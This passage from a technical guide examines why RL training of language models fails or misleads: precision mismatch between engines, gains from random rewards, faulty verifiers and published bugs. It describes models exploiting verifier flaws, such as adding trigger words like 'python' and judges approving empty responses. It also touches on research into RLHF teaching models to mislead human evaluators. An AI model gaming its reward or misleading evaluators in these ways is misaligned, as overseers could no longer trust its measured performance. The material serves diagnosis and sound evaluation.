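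Clipping doesn't solve the problem. In many pipelines the training engine computes both probabilities in the ratio $\rho$, so $\rho$ starts at exactly 1 however much the two engines disagree.

The true-reward run and the learned-reward run use the same two engines, so the mismatch can ruin both. A developer who has only the learned-reward run might blame the reward model when the policy gets worse. The reward curve gives one clue to the cause. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation, the learned reward kept rising while quality fell, whereas a collapse from mismatch lowers the reward that the policy is training on.

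### BF16 against FP16

Qi and colleagues blamed the mismatch on BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use for training. BF16 has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of numbers, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision. FP16, an older format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.0010 in FP16, so rounding errors are roughly eight times smaller in FP16.

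The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range. Very small gradients become zero, so the training code has to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing gradients and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. BF16 avoids this, which helped make it the standard for pretraining. Qi and colleagues found that, with fixed weights, the disagreement between the engines over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

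Qi and colleagues compared this simple change with existing corrections based on importance sampling, which multiplies each gradient term by $\pi/\mu$ to give less weight to responses that the inference engine produces too often. Over a whole response, this ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and can become huge, so practical methods cap large ratios or discard the responses that have them. The table gives the highest training accuracy on the 1,460 problems. The researchers used two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, to guard against faults specific to one code base, and they found and fixed a bug in VeRL.

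| Method | Format | Highest accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO, capping the ratio of each token | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, discarding responses with a large ratio | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The algorithms performed almost equally well in FP16, so their differences in BF16 seem to reflect how well each tolerates disagreement between the engines, which is not what most people compare algorithms to learn. Using 32-bit numbers (FP32) for inference alone also stabilised BF16 training, but made inference nearly three times slower. Outside the sanity test, FP16 runs were more stable or learned faster with a 14-billion-parameter model, a model derived from Llama, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through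 only a few of its many subnetworks.

### What a pass means when the score is training accuracy

A model can raise its training accuracy by memorising answers. In a run of 1,000 steps, it trains on each of the 1,460 problems about 44 times. It already gave the right answer at least a fifth of the time before training, so it may only need to learn which of its usual answers to each problem earns the reward.

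Memorisation matters less when testing an optimiser than when measuring mathematical ability. To memorise answers from rewards alone, the pipeline still has to sample, score, compute advantages and update the weights more or less correctly. But 99% training accuracy doesn't show that the model learned anything it can use on new problems. Qi and colleagues also report results on AIME 2024, a competition exam, where the FP16 run scored 39% and the best stable BF16 run scored 34%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is one and a half problems. A better check would be to set aside a few hundred of the filtered problems before training. If accuracy reaches 99% on the training problems and stays near its starting level on the held-out ones, the optimiser works but the model has mostly memorised the answers.

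Qi and colleagues treat a failure as strong evidence that an algorithm is badly designed, and say that a pass guarantees nothing about other tasks. Their own results suggest that a failure is evidence only against the tested combination of algorithm, engines and number format, because GRPO failed in BF16 but did about as well as the other methods in FP16. Someone who had tested GRPO only in BF16 could have rejected a sound algorithm.

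The threshold also needs some tolerance. The method that discards responses peaked at exactly the 95% threshold, and accuracy at each step is measured on only 64 problems. It makes sense to average accuracy over at least one full pass through the data, and to keep training well after a run first crosses the threshold, since several of these runs improved for a long time before they collapsed.

### Whether the FP16 result has held

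Later work supports the diagnosis that mismatch alone can cause a collapse, but it also shows that FP16 isn't always necessary or enough to prevent one.

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for the diagnosis in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. They wrote an inference engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly, and compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on Qi and colleagues' 1,460 problems. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. In a second vLLM run, $\rho$ used the probabilities vLLM had recorded during sampling, and the reward still fell to about 0.4. Further runs with two other seeds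 and with a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

The VeXact run had no mismatch but would still have failed a 95% threshold, possibly because the problems were chosen for a different model. For a new model, a matched reference run is a safer standard than a fixed threshold.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, showed that training in BF16 can also be stable. They trained the same DeepSeek model on the same problems, running each engine in either compiled or eager mode. Compiled mode merges neighbouring operations and can skip some intermediate rounding, while eager mode runs the operations one at a time. Training was stable when both engines used the same mode, whichever it was, and collapsed when they used different ones. Stability therefore depended on whether the two engines rounded in the same places, and BF16 rounding alone can't explain the collapses.

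Ke and colleagues then changed where the training engine rounds numbers, without changing the inference engine. All the ordinary BF16 runs on four Qwen models collapsed. Changing the rounding only in the calculations that encode each token's position prevented collapse in every run and added about 1–2% to the time spent on training computations. They tested only one family of models and two sets of maths problems, so other architectures may need changes elsewhere.

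#### A test with an obvious best answer

A much smaller test led to a similar conclusion. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes how the team checked a new version of GRPO in TRL, its training library. The reward was minus the number of tokens in the output, so the best policy was to stop immediately. A working algorithm should learn this within a few steps, but with the default settings it didn't. The team then varied the number formats and the learning rate:

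| Training weights | Training calculations | Inference | Learning rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-6}$ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | $10^{-5}$ | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | $10^{-6}$ | Yes |

The default run failed even though it used the most precise training calculations available. It succeeded when training used the inference engine's lower precision. Hugging Face calls the cause phantom clipping. Here $\rho$ compares a probability from the training engine with one from the inference engine, so the difference in rounding can push $\rho$ past the clipping limit even when the policy has hardly changed, and the token then contributes no gradient. The model also learned the task when the team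 removed the rounding difference from $\rho$ but still computed gradients in FP32.

Hugging Face concludes that training fails when the formats differ and the learning rate is too low to overcome the difference. The fifth row doesn't fit this conclusion, because everything there is in BF16. A likely explanation is that BF16 weights are too coarse for such small updates. For example, adding $10^{-6}$ to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1.

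#### An FP16 run that collapsed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, provide the main evidence against FP16 as a general fix. When they trained Qwen3 base models on about 13,000 maths problems, a run in FP16 collapsed much as the BF16 runs had. They argue that mismatch grows during training along with the noise in the gradients, rather than being a fixed amount of numerical noise, and that smaller updates keep it down. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch but slowed early learning.

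Their solution is to start at the higher rate and begin halving it some time after responses suddenly become longer. In their runs, the average length roughly tripled around step 100, well before the collapse near step 300. Longer responses give the engines' outputs more chances to differ. Zhang and colleagues proved that the gradient error has an upper limit, which grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the limit ninefold. The schedule stabilised both the BF16 and FP16 runs.

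The result means that a developer can't assume switching to FP16 will fix the problem, though it doesn't refute Qi and colleagues' experiments, which used other data and mostly other models. The importance sampling corrections don't transfer reliably either. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, capping each token's ratio was the only correction that prevented a collapse, but in Qi and colleagues' test, training collapsed with that method and discarding whole responses worked. Zhong and colleagues combined the two methods and came close to their run without mismatch, but they had that run available to tune against.

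#### Other fixes

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to stabilise, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different subnetworks in the two engines and change its probability a lot. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this adds rare but very large disagreements to the ordinary rounding error. They also noticed that a fixed cap on $\pi/\mu$ acts mainly on tokens with low probability. If the training engine's odds for a token are twice the inference engine's, the ratio is 1.9 when the training probability is 0.1 but only 1.01 when it is 0.99. They instead used a cap of $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability and $\lambda$ is a constant, so the cap gets tighter as $p$ rises. This cap gave the best average score over five maths benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts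 models they tried.

The most thorough fix is to make the two engines agree to the last bit. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, developers checked every operation in the forward pass for exact agreement with a training library and demonstrated this on GSM8K. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a report from the company Fireworks on training a much larger model, GLM-5.2. In that report, a run without exact matching lost about 45% of its tokens to clipping and its reward collapsed around step 20, while a run with exactly matching engines clipped nothing and stayed stable. Other developers are moving towards even lower-precision numbers to save time. In *FP8-RL* (2026), Qiu, Yu and colleagues use 8-bit formats and rely on importance sampling to correct the larger mismatch.

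A developer can measure the disagreement in minutes by scoring the same responses in both engines, but the average difference predicts poorly whether training will collapse. In Zhong and colleagues' first vLLM run, the usual summary measures, which compared the training engine's probabilities before and after updates, stayed almost flat while the reward fell. Ke and colleagues' change to the position calculations reduced the average disagreement by only 3–22% on the three models they measured, yet it prevented every collapse. A slower but direct test is to train on a filtered set of solvable problems, using the same engines, number formats and response lengths as the planned run.

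## Random and faulty rewards in language-model training

Developers usually take a rising score in a true-reward run as evidence that the optimiser works. A 2025 result cast doubt on this inference, because a popular language model improved nearly as much when trained on rewards decided by coin flips as on correct ones. In simulated control, useless rewards had produced good agents because of episode length or the content of offline datasets. Neither cause applies directly to GRPO. It subtracts the mean reward, so a constant reward has no effect, and it trains on text the model has just written rather than on an offline dataset.

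### Why coin flips should change nothing on average

Suppose a model with probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a coin decides the reward $R$, with mean $c$. Because the coin ignores the response, the expected policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = c \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

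The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so they can't all increase at once, and the updates from random rewards cancel on average. GRPO's updates also cancel on average before clipping. If coin flips give four responses the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1, −1, but the opposite signs were just as likely. Each response therefore has an expected advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong.

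This result is about the average direction of one update. Any single batch still changes the weights, and over hundreds of updates these random changes can add up and shift the average score, even if no update is biased in any direction. For example, a model that is already at its best can only get worse. But if accuracy rises by a large amount in run after run, something other than the reward must be biasing the updates towards higher accuracy.

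### The spurious-reward experiments

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps. They varied only the reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, where the model started at 49.4%.

| A response earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
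| Its answer matched the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

The zero-gradient argument applies only to the coin-flip reward. The wrong answers that earned reward were ones the model often gave, and many were close to correct, so Shao and colleagues suggest that the model was still being rewarded for mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to state its answer in a form the checker could read to earn any reward.

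Randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses instead of half still eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none produced no change. At 0.1%, with 16 responses per prompt and 64 prompts per batch, only about one prompt per batch has a rewarded response and contributes to the update. GRPO compensates for this rarity by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a lone rewarded response an advantage of about 3.9.

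Other model families behaved differently. OLMo2-7B improved only with correct rewards and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative ones, and their scores stayed flat or fell with the rest. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that train with very little supervision, and found that they worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

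### Clipping as a source of direction

Shao and colleagues traced the direction to GRPO's clipping. Each batch of responses served for eight gradient updates, so the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current and original probability could drift away from 1. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping then removes one of the two pushes that would otherwise cancel:

| Current ratio $\rho$ | If the coin gave a positive advantage | If it gave a negative advantage | Average push |
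|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pulls a token back towards the probability it had when the model generated it, but for likely tokens the effect is one-sided. If a token starts at 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the token's probability up. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a small change in either direction reaches a limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen the model's common habits without making rare ones common.

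Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers and, having no interpreter, made up the code's output. These answers were right 61% of the time, against 28% for answers in words alone. Training on random rewards amplified this habit, raising the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Forcing the model to start with a sentence announcing Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was less accurate with code than without, and the Llama models tested for this wrote none, so these models had no comparable habit to amplify.

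When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping, the average gain disappeared, which is good evidence that clipping matters in this set-up. But two of their three methods of preventing it changed the batch sizes and so made only an eighth as many updates, which alone could flatten the accuracy curve. The third switched clipping off in the code, and runs with some seeds still reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper. In the abstract of a February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and warn that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in ability.

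### Test problems that the model had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed that training on random rewards helps Qwen recall answers it has memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked for the rest.

| Problems completed word for word | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
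| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless many of the problems were in Qwen's training data.

Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps to avoid contamination, and trained on 700 of each kind. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the best of its 16 attempts before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Reversed rewards, given for wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

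The audit is convincing evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen2.5. The arithmetic experiment is less conclusive about the cause of the gains, because its problems differ from those in MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with these calculations. Contamination and clipping are also compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favours memorised answers because the model already gives them high probability.

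*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies groups of layers that it claims switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had only learned to present its answers properly would show the same change.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a prompt, badly hurt the performance of the Qwen base models. Without the template, and always choosing the most likely token, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the trained versions. Shao and colleagues report that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise its score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in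 the prompt, which requires no training.

### Algorithms that stay flat

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the optimiser. If the true gradient is zero, an algorithm that follows it should leave accuracy unchanged on average across seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others in its group and doesn't clip. REBEL adjusts the model until the change in two responses' relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. Both kept accuracy flat on random rewards and improved it on correct ones. PPO and GRPO could drift a long way on random rewards, and GRPO's accuracy rose with one seed and fell with another.

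They found the same bias in a task without language, a choice between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient did not. Memorised answers can't explain that result. It supports the clipping explanation, but doesn't show how much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from clipping.

Shao and colleagues report that training the full-size model with GRPO and random rewards gave consistent gains over several seeds, while Oertell and colleagues report both gains and losses. Because the studies used few seeds and different settings, either pattern could be typical.

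### Stronger models and paired checkpoints

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. They derived an upper limit on the clipping effect that shrinks with the step size, and concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal of its own. In their account, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, which makes outputs less varied, but lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't confined to the Qwen-Math family.

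Their alternative explanation depends on the model's strength. A model that is usually right writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards do it less damage. Shao and colleagues had already rejected a simpler version of this idea, because if most rewarded answers are right, most penalised ones are too. This seems a better explanation of why a strong model loses little than of why it gains twenty points.

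Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran the best-controlled comparison so far. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining on general text and one from shortly afterwards, early in "mid-training", a stage with more task-focused data. They had each checkpoint write a set of responses to generated arithmetic word problems and assigned the rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, keeping the responses and rewards the same, with 16 runs per combination.

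| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair of rows, the coin rewarded the same wrong answers, so the mid-training checkpoint's larger gain must come from something in the checkpoint itself, not from the number of wrong answers rewarded. The problems were new, so the model is also unlikely to have recalled their answers, though it may have practised similar problems.

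In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The improvement apparently depends on a cue about the type of task, but not on an actual problem.

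Mao and colleagues propose that random rewards reveal abilities that a model already has but doesn't use reliably. Their results fit this, but the mechanism is unsettled, and they acknowledge that the model may just be learning to produce its answers more consistently. The average gains are also much smaller than those of the best runs. In ordinary training on random rewards, where the model keeps writing new responses, the same mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average. That gain came from four of its eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. An experiment with one seed on one checkpoint could therefore have found either a large gain or none.

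### Reading a rising curve

These explanations attribute the gain to the optimiser, the starting model, the prompts or the test, not to the random reward, and several causes probably act together. So a developer who trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers and sees MATH-500 rise by 20 points has learned very little about the reward path, because a bug that replaced every verdict with a coin flip could have produced the same rise. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If we treat the two scores as independent, the limited number of test questions alone gives that difference a margin of error of about 5.4 points.

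The logged training reward can reveal some faults. If a coin flip replaced the verifier, the logged reward would stay near 0.5 even as accuracy rose. But it would not reveal a bug that assigns a working verifier's verdicts to the wrong responses within each group. The model would get no useful information from these rewards, but their average would still equal the true share of correct answers. If accuracy rose for some other reason, the logged reward would rise too, and the run would look healthy.

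A good negative control copies this bug on purpose. The developer shuffles the verifier's rewards within each group before computing advantages. The shuffled rewards have the same mean and spread as the real ones, which coin flips don't, and the expected gradient before clipping is still zero. The gap between the ordinary run and the shuffled run, over several seeds, measures what the reward contributed. Some further checks are useful:

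- Reverse the verdicts. Accuracy should fall, as it did on Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems. If it rises, the reward isn't what drives the curve.
- Test on generated problems, or on problems newer than the model.
- Repeat the run on a model from another family. Shao and colleagues recommend this for any new training method.
- Measure the starting score with the best simple prompt available, and not only with the training template.
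- Set a high final score as the pass mark. Random rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about 71% on MATH-500, well short of the 95% that Qi and colleagues' test requires on its own set of problems.

Improvement on shuffled rewards doesn't prove that the code is faulty, because correct GRPO code can also drift. Running the same test with RLOO helps to distinguish a fault from drift. If RLOO also improves on shuffled rewards over many seeds, the developer should look for a leak of information about the answers.

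### False positives and false negatives in the true reward

So far, the true reward has meant a correct verdict on every answer, but real verifiers reward some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). For example, a verifier that compares answers as strings will reject "0.5" if the stored answer is "1/2". In programming tasks, a wrong program can pass because unit tests check only some inputs.

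The way the verifier finds the final answer in the text matters a great deal. In a small test, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 500 solutions to GSM8K problems, and another language model, acting as judge, identified the final answer in each. By that standard 140 solutions were right. Three simple ways of extracting the answer made very different errors on the same texts:

| The program looks for the answer | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | $J$ |
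|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 3.6% | 15.8% | 0.81 |
| In the last number | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.90 |
| Between answer tags | 68.6% | 0.6% | 0.31 |

The last column is a measure of how much information survives. Let $\rho^+$ be the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a right answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

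$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ right and wrong answers earn the same on average, which is the coin flip again, and below zero the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so its signal isn't exactly proportional to $J$.)

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compiled error rates from 58 studies. Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7–14% of right ones on average, and 42–65% on general science questions. Four configurations of widely used rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent answers. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the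 tests but was known to be wrong. Language-model judges also tend to be too lenient, and some approve a response consisting only of a colon.

The stored answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. In a true-reward run, the model's correct answer to a problem with a faulty reference solution might receive no reward, and the developer might blame the optimiser for not reaching 100%.

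### Random errors usually slow learning

If verdicts are wrong at random, the model can't learn to exploit the mistakes. In theory, such errors slow learning when $J$ is positive, prevent it when $J$ is zero and cause collapse when $J$ is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agree with this. In one study they describe, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

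After the spurious-reward experiments, any gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 needs a check that the reward caused it. In this study, the model didn't learn when the rewards were reversed on half the questions, so its gain with 40% reversed seems to depend on the information left in the reward. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed with 30% reversed, where $J$ is still 0.4.

### Systematic errors can cap or destroy performance

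Most real verifier errors follow a pattern, such as a format or a phrase, that a model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could always compute the right answer, they tracked both the faulty verifier's reward and the true reward.

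| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives, at 20% or 50% | Delay, usually with a similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | Delay |
| Accepts answers that are close enough | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to nearly zero |

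The models avoided the false negatives by dropping the format that triggered them. This suggests that the answer-tag extractor above might do less lasting harm than one would expect from its $J$ of 0.31, because a model can learn to use the tags.

Accepting close answers caused a different problem. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so all the responses in a group earned a reward of 1 and GRPO had no reward differences to learn from. Accuracy stopped rising but didn't fall, because learning to calculate approximately doesn't conflict with calculating correctly.

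The same kind of error can have very different results depending on the keyword. Models trained with "Certainly" added the word at the start and still calculated properly. Those trained with "python" wrote code and invented its output, which was usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies in this experiment of 85.6% with the correct verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

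Shao and colleagues also rewarded every response containing "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500. The same faulty reward can help one model on one task and ruin another model on a different task, depending on whether the behaviour accompanying the keyword is useful. The verifier's error rate before training isn't enough to predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when false positives were very rare at the start. The harm depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much better responses with the trigger scored than those without it. A keyword that earned the reward only half the time wasn't worth exploiting.

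The effect of rewarding format also depends on the model. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box raised its accuracy by 13.8 points. In the small GSM8K test, rewarding the 0.5-billion-parameter model only for answer tags lowered its accuracy from 0.228 to 0.025 in 100 steps, while the share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000. When accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, both improved, with accuracy rising from 0.258 to 0.325. Each result comes from a single seed, but a fall from 23% to 3% is too large to be due to the test questions alone.

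### Telling a bad verifier from a bad optimiser

A developer who logs only the verifier's reward can't distinguish these cases. The remedy is a second, stricter check, such as a more careful answer comparison, extra unit tests, or a person reading a sample of responses. It must not feed into training. The two curves together then narrow down the cause:

| Verifier's reward | Stricter check | Where to look first |
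|---|---|---|
| Rises to nearly 1 | Levels off low | False positives that the model has learned to trigger |
| Rises | Falls | False positives whose trigger gets in the way of right answers |
| Rises slowly | Rises slowly | Rejected right answers, random errors, or a slow optimiser |
| Stays low | Stays high | Rejected right answers |
| Flat or falling | Flat or falling | The optimiser, its settings, or a mismatch between engines |

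For the case in the third row, the developer can reread a sample of rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejections, which found that 38.5% of the answers were correct. They also describe a training comparison where fixing such errors raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

It's best to take these samples throughout training, because a verifier's error rate changes with the policy. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which judged answers without a stored solution, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Several seeds are also needed. In another of the studies, a language-model judge ruined five of ten otherwise identical runs, mostly by approving empty responses.

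## Published bugs and which checks would have caught them

Developers seldom publish their bugs, and those who do rarely say which test would have found them sooner. But the descriptions are often detailed enough to work out what a run with the ground-truth reward would have shown.

### Two months lost to normalisation

Rahtz reimplemented Christiano and colleagues' preference method as a side project. *Lessons Learned* reports that the first complete version wouldn't train, and that finding out why took a couple of months. Rahtz traced the failure to faulty normalisation of both the rewards and the pixel data fed to the reward predictor. The predictor's accuracy on comparisons had looked fine throughout. However, feeding in the difference between successive frames worked much better than feeding in the frames themselves, which was surprising in such a simple environment. This suggested a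 normalisation problem, because subtracting one frame from the next sets the unchanging background to zero.

Accuracy couldn't have revealed the reward fault, because it only measures how often the preferred clip gets the higher total. If faulty code changes the scores of two equally long clips from 2 and 1 to 2,000 and 1,000, the same clip still has the higher total, but the optimiser receives rewards a thousand times too large.

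A run on the environment's true reward would probably have passed, because it skips the predictor and the code that rescales its output. That would have ruled out the optimiser and narrowed the search to the reward side, where the bug was. A second run, with the true reward sent through the rescaling code, might then have failed. If the first run passes and the second fails, the fault is in the few lines that only the second uses. Neither run would have exposed the pixel fault unless the policy received the same badly normalised pixels.

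Rahtz's second bug was in the predictor's dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. The predictor processes the two clips in a pair with two copies of the same network. Both copies should switch off the same parts, but Rahtz's code switched off different parts in each. Correcting this broke training completely, although the predictor's accuracy looked exactly the same. A true-reward run doesn't use the predictor, so it would have passed before and after the correction. The only check that covers this kind of change is repeating the whole learned-reward run on several seeds.

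Rahtz advises against writing your own reinforcement learning algorithm when it is only one component of a larger system, because you can never be sure whether a bug is in the algorithm or the rest of the system. Using a tested library leaves fewer places to search if the true-reward run fails. The run is still needed because the settings and the code connecting the library to the rest of the system are new.

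### A reversed reward that still produced fluent text

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model on human judgements, for example to continue a text with positive sentiment. A code refactor introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text with negative sentiment.

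The account fits a double reversal. The policy should maximise $r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, which pays the policy for drifting away from natural language. If the sign of the KL term is also wrong inside the expression, the result is

$$-(r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}) = -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The two errors cancel in the KL term but not in the score. The KL divergence would have stayed in its normal range, and if the code logged the reward after reversing it, the reward curve would have risen as it should. A developer would have had to read the samples or log the reward model's raw score to notice the problem.

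A true-reward run would have caught this quickly, provided the true reward went through the reversed code. For example, if the true reward were 1 for every response containing a given word, the model would soon have stopped using the word. AgileRL's fixed-target probe would have caught the bug in the same way. A coin-flip reward would have missed it, because the reward would be random with or without the reversal. Training on deliberately reversed rewards would have been the most striking test, because the score would have risen instead of falling.

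The bug also shows that a control can quickly go out of date. The code had presumably worked before the reorganisation, but a true-reward run from that time would have been no evidence about the new version. A probe that takes a few minutes is short enough to rerun after every change.

### Missing stories in a study of misleading answers

The most consequential case concerns a published finding. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary training on human feedback can make a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. In one of their tasks, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but their inspection of the code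 raised doubts, which they set out in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

Their first clue was that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. The supplied starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases. In the code they found two problems:

- The policy saw only the beginning of each story. The code allowed 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the model in use, accepts 4,096. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, about 86–88% did not.
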